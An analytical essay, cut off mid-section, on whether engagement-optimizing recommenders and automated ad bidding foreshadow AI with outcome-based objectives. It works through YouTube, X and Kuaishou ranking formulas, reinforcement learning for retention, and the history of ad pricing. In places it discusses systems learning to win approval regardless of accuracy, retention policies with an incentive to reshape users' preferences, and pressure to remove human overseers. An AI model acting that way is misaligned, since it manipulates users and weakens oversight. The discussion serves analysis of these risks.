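# Recommender and ad-bidding systems as a precedent for giving AI outcome-based objectives

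## Output-directed and world-directed objectives, and what the precedent is meant to show

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular person, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos beside the one playing on YouTube, or the films on a Netflix home page. An ad auction fills an advertising slot on a web page just before the page appears. Companies run both with machine learning, and they aim both at things people do afterwards, such as clicking, watching for an hour or buying a pair of shoes. Feeds and ad markets are the largest commercial case of machine learning aimed at results in the world rather than at producing work that somebody inspects and accepts.

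Some writers on AI safety treat this history as a precedent. They expect companies to give more capable AI systems the same type of objective wherever they can measure results, and they expect this to cause trouble. Whether the history supports them depends on what companies designed recommender and ad-bidding systems to maximize, whether the companies got it, and what else happened as a result.

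### How feeds and ad auctions work

A recommender system builds a feed from a pool of candidates, such as everything a user's friends have posted since yesterday. It estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate and shows the candidates roughly in descending order of that estimate. It then records what the user did and uses that record in the next round of estimates. The order matters because people rarely reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Older feeds, such as Twitter's before 2016, mostly listed posts from the accounts a user followed, in chronological order. Clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits are together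 called engagement, and each platform has its own formula for weighing them.

Advertising slots work differently because several companies will pay for the same slot. Google holds an auction each time someone searches or opens a page that shows its ads, with a separate auction for each location on the page. An advertiser states in advance the most it will pay for a click. Google discards ads below a minimum quality and ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with Google's assessment of the ad and the page it links to, and with the circumstances of the search (the words, location, device and time). A relevant ad can therefore beat one with a higher bid. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a man who searches for pizza; the next person to search for pizza sets off a new auction, which may have a different result. Nobody could consider each auction separately,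 and many advertisers now let software set their bids.

### Two kinds of objective

Suppose a shoe company hands its advertising to an AI system. The company could tell it to "write an ad that the client approves". Someone at the company then reads the draft and accepts it or sends it back, and nothing that happens after publication affects the system's score. The company could instead tell it to "raise sales". An ad that everyone in the office dislikes would then count as a success if the shoes sell. The system could also change who sees the ad, or when, which might work better than changing the text.

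The instruction about approval sets an output-directed objective, which is a target for the system's output that someone judges without considering its later effects. The instruction about sales sets a world-directed objective, which is a target for a state of the world that the output should bring about. Let x be the ad. An output-directed system looks for the x with the highest J(x), where J is a judgement a person could make from x alone. A world-directed system looks for the x with the highest E[Y | x], the expected value of Y given x, where Y is the number of shoes sold afterwards. To estimate that expectation, the system needs a model of how people react to ads, which it has to build from records of what people did. A system that maximizes J doesn't need such a model, at least as long as J is a fixed standard.

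Advertisers on Facebook can choose between two objectives much like these by changing one setting. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for people who buy ads through the company's programming interface, gives the example of an advertiser with an app to promote. The advertiser can set the optimization goal to "reach" and spend about $10 for 1,000 daily unique views, or set it to "app installs" and spend $10 for each install. The campaign objective is the same in both cases, and Meta charges for impressions (showings of the ad) in both. Under the install setting, however, Meta shows the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. Reach is close to a deliverable, since Meta can supply and count it without knowing what any viewer did next.

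Sales and installs enter the software only as numbers. An outcome metric is a recorded number that stands for a result in the world, such as clicks, watch time or conversions (the purchases or sign-ups that an advertiser wants from an ad). A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the thing someone wants. Watch time is an outcome metric, and for a company that wants satisfied viewers, it is also a proxy for satisfaction. The client's approval is a proxy for a good ad but not an outcome metric, because it is a judgment of the draft rather than a record of the ad's effects. Even a count of sales is a proxy if it includes customers who would have bought the shoes without seeing the ad.

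*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which draws on case studies of recommender systems, describes three steps by which a company optimizes for an outcome. People at the company identify the outcome and turn it into a concept, then express the concept as a metric, either written by hand or learned from data, and finally use the metric to adjust the recommendations. Part of the intended outcome can be lost at each step. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this explicit for engagement. Designers pick engagement signals as indicators of value to the user, the platform or someone else, but the signals will not fully match any specific value in all cases. Companies use them anyway because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, engagement gives the platform feedback on every post. A platform may want revenue and contented users, but nobody can trace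 either one back to the decision to show a particular post to a particular person at a particular moment.

### Tools, agents and supervision

The distinction between the two kinds of objective comes from an argument over whether advanced AI would advise people or act for them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then tells a person what that action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. An agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes,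 shows the best one and lets the user decide what to do. He thought tools were far safer than agents, and also more likely to be how AI developed, because practically all existing software could run as a tool.

This line separates reporting from acting, and a recommender system does both. Like a tool, it scores options and displays the best ones, which the user is free to ignore. But the score is the chance that this user will click, so displaying the post is itself the action that raises P, the parameter being maximized. Karnofsky saw no reason for Google Maps to trick anyone, because it has no single parameter to maximize. That reason no longer applies once a company chooses what to display for its effect on the user.

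The category of output-directed objectives also has no sharp boundary, as Stuart Armstrong showed in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky. If people grade an AI system's summaries by their own reactions, a capable enough system will score best with whatever summary gets the reaction, accurate or not. Readers objected that Armstrong was assuming a much more powerful and opaque machine than Karnofsky had in mind, which seems fair. But a milder form of the point applies to the shoe company. The client's approval is an inspection while the client checks drafts against a standard, but it becomes an outcome in the world like any other once the system has learned from thousands of verdicts which phrases this client falls for. To tell which kind of objective a system has, one therefore needs to know what it learned from as well as how its instructions are worded.

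The economic case against Karnofsky's forecast comes from the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that customers want to be at their destination, and that good directions are only a substitute. Having a person approve each step also slows the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast, and the firm gains more by removing the overseer as the software gets better. Gwern's example of an agent replacing a tool is YouTube, which moved its recommender from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Gwern allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow such changes, but thinks the pressure to make them will always exist. This is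 a strong argument about the direction of change, but Gwern doesn't estimate how fast it will happen, and the pressure matters much less if regulators can hold it off for decades than if they can do so for only a year or two.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, draws a different distinction, based on how people train a system. In process-based systems, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning at each step. Outcome-based systems learn end to end from final results. For example, an outcome-based AI business adviser learns about trades, product launches and hiring from business returns, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly. This distinction is similar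 to the one between raising sales and satisfying a client, but not identical. A program that writes the whole ad in one go and learns only from the client's yes or no is outcome-based by Ought's definition, even though its objective is output-directed.

Ought also called outcome-based optimization an "attractor". A team builds a system out of parts it understands, starts to track one overall number, and finds that it can nearly always improve that number by tuning all the parts together. After that, the parts no longer make sense on their own, and going back is hard. In 2022 Ought counted ranking and recommendation among the small, fairly interpretable steps that machine learning performed inside larger systems, which is odd because feeds look like the obvious example of an attractor. Ought thought it was still unclear whether outcome-based optimization would prevail.

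### Three claims

Applied to feeds and advertising, these arguments come down to three claims, which call for different evidence:

1. Adoption: once companies could measure an outcome, they optimized it directly.
2. Harm: this optimization caused identifiable harm.
3. Extension: developers and their customers will make the same choice for more general AI.

The word "directly" makes the adoption claim look doubtful if the outcome is what a company ultimately wants, such as users who are still happy with the product in five years, because nobody can connect that to a single ranking decision. The weaker claim worth testing is that companies optimized whatever they could record that was closest to their goal. Evidence against this claim would include a company that had the records for years but kept selling or ranking by deliverables, a company that tried an outcome metric and then went back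 to work that people inspect, or signs that hand-written rules determine most of what users see. A company that replaced one outcome metric with another would not count against it.

In a written statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed manipulation by recommender systems among the risks of existing AI. He said these systems gradually modify users' preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, proposes a more detailed mechanism. In this account, recommender systems learn mostly from fast, emotional reactions because those are the easiest to predict. Users respond to what they see, and their responses become new training data. Over millions of people, this loop produces polarization and distress that nobody intended. Lerman grants that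 researchers still debate whether social media cause poor mental health. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon blamed the pursuit of engagement metrics for harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative", though they held that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

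Testing whether the objective causes the harm requires comparing different ways of ranking on the same platform with the same users, changing as little else as possible. If people fare just as badly with a chronological feed, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in what other people post. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, attributes the harms instead to design choices that firms make when they face no serious competitor. If so, the same kind of objective might do much less damage in a market with many competitors. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute warns against blaming only algorithms or only users, since many effects arise from the two together and researchers are not close to observing the whole feedback loop between them.

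*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, makes the extension claim almost word for word. It says that the technology and incentives to optimize such models for sales, votes or attention already exist. It adds that AI companies have built some guardrails against catastrophic outcomes, but that no comparable constraint stops anyone from optimizing a model for sales or social media engagement. The paper attributes the problem to competition, whereas the ProMarket article attributes it to a lack of competition, and the two explanations are hard to reconcile for the same market.

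*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, draws a different lesson from the same history. It criticizes chatbot training as myopic because each reply is scored by the user's immediate satisfaction, much as early recommender systems scored each item by clicks. When platforms later turned to long-term value, it adds, they mostly measured it as retention or sustained engagement. The paper proposes training for people's well-being over months and years, which would be a more ambitious world-directed objective, whereas Ought would turn away from outcomes altogether. So people who accept the precedent can still disagree about whether the mistake was pursuing outcomes in the world at all or choosing ones that were too short-term and too easy to measure.

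As a forecast, the extension claim starts from an unusually favourable case. Feedback on a feed is immediate and nearly free, and one bad recommendation does little harm. Ought points out that outcome data for decades-long forecasts, public policy and long-range planning range from expensive to impossible to gather, so there may be no number to optimize. The claim would be damaged more by fields where results are easy to record but customers still keep paying for finished work that they inspect. It would gain support if developers outside media and advertising moved to outcome metrics soon after getting access to them.

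## How recommender systems turn clicks and watch time into rankings

Large platforms recommend items in stages. One program narrows millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Another estimates what the user would do with each candidate, and a formula turns the estimates into a score. Further rules adjust the order before the user sees the results. Engineers test changes to a stage on a random sample of users and keep those that improve the company's metrics. If companies do optimize outcomes directly, at least one part of this process must aim at an outcome, but it isn't obvious which, since most of the machine learning goes into making predictions.

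### Finding candidates

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described the two neural networks that YouTube used at the time, one to find candidates and one to rank them. The first network learned by playing a guessing game. Given a person's past views and searches, along with facts such as location and device, it had to pick out the video this person watched next from among millions. The network turns the user into a list of numbers u and each video j into a list v_j, and it gives video i the probability

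P(i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u).

YouTube then finds candidates by looking up the few hundred videos whose lists best match u. The engineers counted a completed view as a correct answer. They also had thumbs-up clicks and survey responses, but views were orders of magnitude more plentiful.

YouTube's engineers called predicting the next video a user would watch a surrogate problem, because they wanted good recommendations rather than the predictions themselves. They found that the choice of surrogate mattered a great deal in live tests but was very hard to assess from old data. For example, a user who has just searched for Taylor Swift is most likely to watch a video from the search results page next, so an accurate predictor would fill the home page with the same results. Home pages like that performed very badly. The engineers therefore hid the order of past searches from the network,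 which made its recommendations better even though it had less information for prediction. They also trained it on views that started outside YouTube's recommendations, even on other websites, because the system would otherwise have had difficulty surfacing new videos. And they took the same number of training examples from every user, so that a small group of heavy viewers wouldn't dominate.

### Predicting watch time

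The second network scores only a few hundred videos, so it can use much more information about each one. The most useful information is the user's history with similar items, such as how many videos they have watched from the same channel. The network also considers which videos the user recently saw and ignored, and ranks them lower the next time the page loads.

YouTube trained this network to estimate how long the user would watch by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability p of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Logistic regression models the odds, p/(1 − p), as e^z, where z is the network's output. Normally each training example counts once, but YouTube counted an impression that led to a click T times, where T is the time the user then spent watching. An impression without a click still counted once.

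Take a video with N impressions and k clicks, and suppose the network assigns the same p to all of them. Training looks for the p that maximizes

ΣT · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p),

where ΣT is the total time watched. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΣT/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), and therefore

p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k).

We can divide the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N. The top becomes E[T], the average watch time per impression, with ignored impressions counting as zero. The bottom becomes 1 − P, where P = k/N is the click rate. When P is small, 1/(1 − P) is close to 1 + P, so the odds are about E[T](1 + P), which is close to E[T]. The ranker can therefore use e^z as an estimate of expected watch time and sort by it.

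Two invented videos show the difference this makes:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 30 | 300 |
| Total seconds watched | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Learned odds | 3,000/900 = 3.3 | 12,000/960 = 12.5 |
| Actual seconds per impression | 3.0 | 12.0 |

Video A ranks first by clicks, with a click rate of 10% against B's 4%, but B ranks first by watch time by a wide margin. The approximation overstates A's watch time by 11% and B's by 4%, so the method slightly favours videos that attract clicks. This would matter only between videos with nearly equal watch times.

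The formula does not include the video's length, so A would still score below B by the same margin if it were a 30-second clip that everyone who clicked watched to the end. Covington and colleagues were worried about the opposite case, in which ranking by click rate promotes deceptive videos that people open and abandon. They also tested a version without the time weights. For pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted if the network scored the unclicked one higher. Weighting all examples equally raised this error by 4.1%. This was expected because the measure counts watch time, but it confirms that a click predictor and a watch-time predictor order the same page differently.

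### Combining many predictions

A feed of posts usually needs predictions of many actions, and somebody has to decide how much each action is worth. The formula that combines them is the value model. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ,

where P₁ is the probability that this user will take the first action on this post, such as liking it, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that action.

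Twitter, now X, published the weights in its engagement formula in 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan called this the first time a major social media platform had released such a formula. Twitter changed the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored them separately and had to publish them separately too.

Twitter's ranking formula gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. According to Social Media Today, which took its list from the company's documentation, a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 11 for what Twitter called a good click, 0.005 for playing at least half of a video, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web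 page that explains the formula, uses the example of a tweet with a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a reply, 1% of a reply that the author engages with, 15% of a good click and 2% of negative feedback. Leaving retweets aside, multiplying each probability by its weight gives a score of 0.10 + 0.675 + 0.75 + 1.65 − 1.48 = 1.695, and the like adds only 0.10 of this despite being the most probable response. If the chance of negative feedback rises from 2% to 4%, the score falls to 0.215.

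X released a much fuller version of its code in August 2026, this time with the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security site, lists them, and some have direct counterparts in the 2023 formula:

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested" in 2026) | −74 | −43.2 |
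| Report | −369 | −234 |

In Antipov's list, copying the link to a post has the largest positive weight, at 20. Following the author has a weight of 4, and opening an external link has a weight of 0.2. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, and blocking the author has a weight of −31.2.

X multiplies each weight, such as 0.5 for a like and -234 for a report, by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, and without a very large weight it would have almost no effect on the ranking. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012, so the two effects are similar in size. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next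 day to explain the mistake.

In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find no sign that Twitter predicted whether a user would pause over a tweet, because optimizing for involuntary attention tends to amplify trashy content. Twitter's 2026 code does predict this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the release, reports that the code makes about sixty predictions for each post. One is how many seconds the user will spend looking at it, which has a weight of 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, ten expected seconds add as much to the score as an 8% chance of a like, which has a weight of 0.5. The walk-through warns against reading the weights as exchange rates between behaviours, because the typical size of each prediction also matters.

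The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by the commentator Mick, traces the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, which looks more like manual adjustment than fitting to data. X has also built labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count when it ranks a post with that label, but Mick couldn't confirm that the final switch was on. People at X apparently wanted conversation and used predicted replies as a proxy for it, then had to deal with authors who had learned to attract replies without much conversation.

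### Adjusting the order

X adjusts the weighted sum before choosing which posts to show. If the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, a rule compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A last step spreads out posts that resemble each other. The system picks 50 posts and shows 35, because some will fail checks for spam or prohibited material, and those checks are stricter for authors the user doesn't follow.

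People wrote all these rules by hand, which counts somewhat against the idea that measured outcomes decide what users see. But apart from the filters, the rules mostly rescale or rearrange a score made entirely of predicted actions. A post that hardly anyone would respond to stays near the bottom unless it gets the lift for new authors. Narayanan's caution about the 2023 release also applies here. A multiplier in the formula is a poor guide to how many more people will see a post, because reach depends on how users react and how the system then responds to them. Only the company can measure the change in reach, by running experiments.

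### Testing on users

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version of a system and compares the two groups' averages. Covington and colleagues used measures based on past data for everyday development, but relied on live tests for the final decision because the results didn't always match. They kept adjusting the ranking objective in response to live results, though it generally remained a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

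These tests work even for outcomes such as revenue that nobody can trace to a single recommendation. If two large random groups differ only in their ranking software and one group brings in more money, the software is the likely reason. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, of a recommender that combines a slow reasoning model with a fast one. The test ran for ten days in part of the app's local-services business, with 5% of traffic in each group. The company put the gain at hundreds of millions of yuan in revenue a year. A test can therefore measure an outcome much closer to what the company wants than anything the predictors estimate.

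A/B tests are a limited way to pursue a goal. They can only compare versions that engineers have already built, each comparison takes days or longer, and they can't detect effects that appear after the test ends.

### Training for what happens later

YouTube's 2016 ranker and X's weighted sum are both myopic, meaning they score each item by the user's immediate response and ignore later effects on the user. Suppose a viewer would watch one video for 300 seconds and then close the app, but would watch another for 200 seconds and then a further video for 200 more. A myopic ranker would rank the first video higher, but a system that also counts later watch time at 90% of its value would rank the second higher, because 200 + 0.9 × 200 = 380, which is more than 300.

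Reinforcement learning can take account of such sequences. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied it to YouTube. Their software learns a policy π(a | s), the probability of recommending video a to a user in state s, where the state summarizes what the user has done so far. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the whole sequence of interactions. For a recommendation made at time t, the return is

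R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A myopic system has γ = 0. The learning method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each past recommendation in proportion to the return that followed it. The paper's stated goal is the user's long-term satisfaction, but the rewards come from signals such as clicks and watch time, so the longer horizon leaves the old proxy in place.

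YouTube couldn't simulate its users realistically, so its recommender had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, whereas a program that learns a game can play millions of rounds against itself. The logs contain more data on the items that the earlier systems recommended most. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π and β are the probabilities that the new and old systems, respectively, would make the recommendation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one of their simulations, in which there are ten items and item i gives a reward of i. The old system showed item i in proportion to 11 − i, so it showed item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without the correction, the new policy chooses items in proportion to i × (11 − i), so it chooses items 5 and 6 most often. With the correction, it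 learns to choose item 10, which has the highest reward.

A second correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. In another simulation, one item has a reward of 10, the next 9 and all the others 1. The ordinary method puts nearly all the probability on the best item, which wastes the second slot on a page with two. The corrected method splits the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the top two items.

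The full correction for a long sequence would also multiply in the ratios for every later step. If each ratio were 2, ten steps would multiply an update by 1,024, and a few sequences with very large products would outweigh the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the later ratios and accept a small bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their method with corrections that span several steps, and its method also learns only from recorded behaviour.

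The system that Chen and colleagues built only generates candidates, the first stage of the pipeline, so the switch to reinforcement learning that Gwern cites was narrower than it sounds, at least in this paper.

Kuaishou applied reinforcement learning to the value model. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to bring users back sooner. No existing ranker could optimize for that, because a return visit follows a whole session and can't be attributed to any one video. Eight models predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments. Each time a user requests more videos, the policy picks eight weights between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. X's staff set the same kind of weights for everyone, but here the software chooses them for each user and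 each request.

The policy tries to minimize the total

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after the second session, and so on. Kuaishou set γ to 0.95, which gives a gap twenty sessions ahead a little over a third of the weight of the first. Return times are noisy and arrive hours or days late, so the engineers added a second learning signal that includes the watch time and interactions from each request. The policy therefore pursues immediate engagement and return visits together.

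In a simulator based on Kuaishou's data, a basic version of the method that counted only the next return brought users back after 2.001 days on average. Looking beyond the next visit, with γ at 0.9, reduced this to 1.961 days. The engineers' other improvements helped more, and the full method reached 1.892 days. The live test compared the method with an automatic search for good weights. After about 100 days, users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and the share of users who came back the next day had risen by 0.053%. These effects are small, but the company counted 400 million daily users in 2025, and 0.2% of that would be 800,000 people. Much of the gain appeared between day 80 and day 100, so a one-week test would have missed it.

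### One model for the whole pipeline

Since 2025 Kuaishou has tried to replace the separate stages with a single model, OneRec, which generates a list of videos much as a language model generates text. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's. The model first learns from recorded behaviour. Then, in a phase called preference alignment, a separate reward model scores possible lists, and OneRec is trained to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In the first paper, *OneRec* (2025), the larger version of the model raised total watch time over the old system by 1.21% before preference alignment and by 1.68% after it.

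The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares a recommendation model with and without a reward model that chooses among its outputs. On the main Kuaishou feed, the model alone, which already included some reinforcement learning, changed the time people spent in the app by only 0.01% relative to the old system. With the reward model, time spent rose by 0.54%. On the company's Lite app, the gain was 0.06% without the reward model and 1.24% with it. Most of the improvement over the old system therefore came from selecting outputs for predicted reward.

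The next version raised every kind of interaction that Kuaishou measured. But it cut views of cold-start videos, meaning new ones with little viewing history, by 44.7% on the main feed and 36.7% on Lite, according to the company's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). A later variant, described in *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), has separate components for watch time, shares and cold-start videos, each with a fixed quota, so Kuaishou, like X, ended up reserving space for new material by rule. In a week-long test of this variant on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, time spent per device rose by 0.37% and the cold-start measure by 2.09%. Because the market and baseline were different, we can't tell from this test whether the variant recovered the earlier loss.

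All these figures come from the companies' own engineers, who have more reason to publish successes than failures. The figures are therefore better evidence of which metrics the companies tried to raise than of how often they succeeded.

### Where the objective sits

Training in the 2016 YouTube system rewarded the ranker for matching the record of past viewing, and neither of the system's networks was rewarded for how much people watched. Suppose viewers of video B start leaving after 200 seconds instead of 300. The correct odds drop from 12.5 to 8.3, and a ranker that outputs 8.3 is as good a predictor as before, although YouTube has lost a third of the video's watch time. This is an output-directed objective, because training judges each prediction against something that has already happened. That remains true when clicks are weighted by watch time, which only changes what the network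 predicts.

The software introduces the aim when it sorts the predictions. If YouTube reversed the sort order, the same network, with the same accuracy, would fill the home page with the videos people were least likely to watch. A/B tests then push the whole system further towards the outcome, including parts that don't appear in any formula. In the Taylor Swift example, the engineers put the home page's performance ahead of predictive accuracy, withholding useful information from a predictor because the page did better without it. So the system as a whole had a world-directed objective, even though its largest components did not.

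Reinforcement learning trains a component of the system on the objective itself. Training for Kuaishou's retention policy favours whatever weights lead to shorter absences and more engagement, with no correct answer to match. Such a policy can also learn that a recommendation today changes what the user does next week, which gives it an incentive to change users' preferences. A myopic ranker lacks this incentive, but the difference is smaller for the whole system than for the component. If a myopic ranker happens to form habits in users, and the company judges it by how many users return after seven days, the engineers will keep it even though no part of the software estimated its long-term effects.

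Researchers in this field call such a policy an agent by definition. Cai and colleagues, for example, call the recommender the agent and its users the environment. People who worry about AI agents usually mean something that can plan and choose from a wide range of actions. Kuaishou's policy chooses eight numbers, and YouTube's chooses from a catalogue of existing videos. Both learned from records of what people did, and neither works through possible futures before acting. The word fits the older pipelines even less well, unless it also covers the engineers who chose the metric, built the alternatives and decided which one to keep. In 2016, YouTube used two predictors, a sorting rule and a programme of experiments to steer recommendations for more than a billion people towards watch time.

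## How ad buying moved from impressions to conversions, and how automated bidding pursues them

Advertising bills offer a separate check on the adoption claim, the idea that companies optimize an outcome directly once they can measure it. A company can change what its feed maximizes without telling anyone, but an ad seller has to state on the bill what it charges for. The bills need to be read carefully, because an advertiser can now pay for one thing while the bidding software optimizes for another.

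### From impressions to clicks

Early websites sold ad space much as magazines did, at a price per thousand showings, known as CPM (cost per mille). Few buyers asked what the showings achieved. In IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), Amanda Richman, now a Microsoft advertising executive, recalls winning Coca-Cola's digital business for an agency in the late 1990s. The annual budget was $1 million, and the aim was "experimentation and presence, not accountability".

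The accounting firm PwC has surveyed ad sellers since 1996 for the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade association. For about two decades, the reports divided revenue by what advertisers paid for. "Performance" pricing covers payment per click, lead, application or sale, or a share of the seller's revenue. "Hybrid" deals combine performance pricing with payment for impressions. Performance pricing made up only 6% of revenue in early 1999 (IAB, 2000). It became the largest category in 2006 (IAB, 2019) and reached 66% in 2014 (INside Performance Marketing, *Two-Thirds of US Ad Earnings Come from Performance-Based Models*, 2015). The share was slightly lower in IAB (2020).

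| Period | Impressions | Performance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 1999 | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| 2005 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| 2014 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 2018 | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| 2019 | 35% | 63% | 2% |

For 2020, The Current's *A tale of two halves* gives a figure of more than 67%. The series seems to end there, since neither the 2022 nor the 2026 edition of IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* lists a section on pricing models in its contents. IAB warned that the definitions may have changed over the years.

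The table shows a rapid move to performance pricing followed by a long plateau, and most of that move was to clicks. Keyword search grew from 1% of ad revenue in early 2000 to 45% in 2018, and search advertisers generally pay when someone clicks. If nearly all search ads were sold that way, search made up almost three-quarters of performance revenue in 2018. A click is an outcome metric, but it is far from a sale. Lead generation, where the advertiser pays for an inquiry or an application, brought in $3.1 billion of that year's $107.5 billion in ad revenue. Spending on ads priced by impression rose from about $6 billion in 2005 to $37 billion in 2018, even though their share of revenue fell from 46% to 35%, because the market grew more than eightfold.

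### From clicks to conversions and sale value

Advertisers who pay per click still have to decide what a click is worth, and for years they did this by hand for each keyword. *AiAds* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) explains why the Chinese search company Baidu wanted to replace this system. Two people who type the same words at different times or in different places may differ greatly in how likely they are to buy, but the advertiser bids the same amount for both, based on an average. No person can adjust bids for every combination of time, place and user. Large companies hired specialists to keep up with the changing market, but small ones mostly couldn't.

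Baidu also had a commercial motive. Social media and video sites were competing for the same ad budgets, and advertisers who could compare returns moved their money to whichever site gave them more sales per dollar. Yang and colleagues wrote that platforms needed to offer competitive returns to retain those budgets. This is fairly direct evidence for the adoption claim. It also supplies a mechanism, since a seller that optimizes only for clicks risks losing buyers who can measure results across several sellers.

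Baidu's replacement was a target for the average cost per conversion, or target CPA (the letters stand for cost per acquisition or cost per action). Its engineers derived the target from the return an advertiser wants. Suppose a shoe company counts a sign-up on its website as a conversion. Three in ten people who sign up go on to buy, and a purchase brings in $100 before advertising costs. A sign-up is then worth $30 on average. If the company wants a 50% return on its advertising, it can pay at most

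$100 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.5) = $20

per sign-up. The software never sees the reasoning behind the $20. If it finds people who sign up readily and rarely buy, it will meet the target and the company will lose money.

One remedy is to count sales and record the revenue from each. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) describe how bidding products developed in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers. In the oldest, the advertiser supplies a daily budget and keywords, and the software maximizes clicks. Target cost per acquisition (CPA) came later and maximizes conversions. Target return on ad spend generalizes it by giving conversions different values. Suppose one shopper has a 1% chance of buying $50 sandals and another has a 1% chance of buying $200 boots. A target-CPA bidder offers the same amount for both, while a bidder with a return target offers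 four times as much for the second.

Even the value of a sale doesn't capture everything that matters to an advertiser. *Auto-bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-free Adaptation* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), written partly at the shopping company Taobao, points out that two advertisers with the same CPA target may want different bidding behaviour. The paper's method infers each advertiser's preferences from its bidding history. A count of conversions also doesn't establish that the ads caused them, which is a question for experiments.

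### Advertisers who still buy impressions

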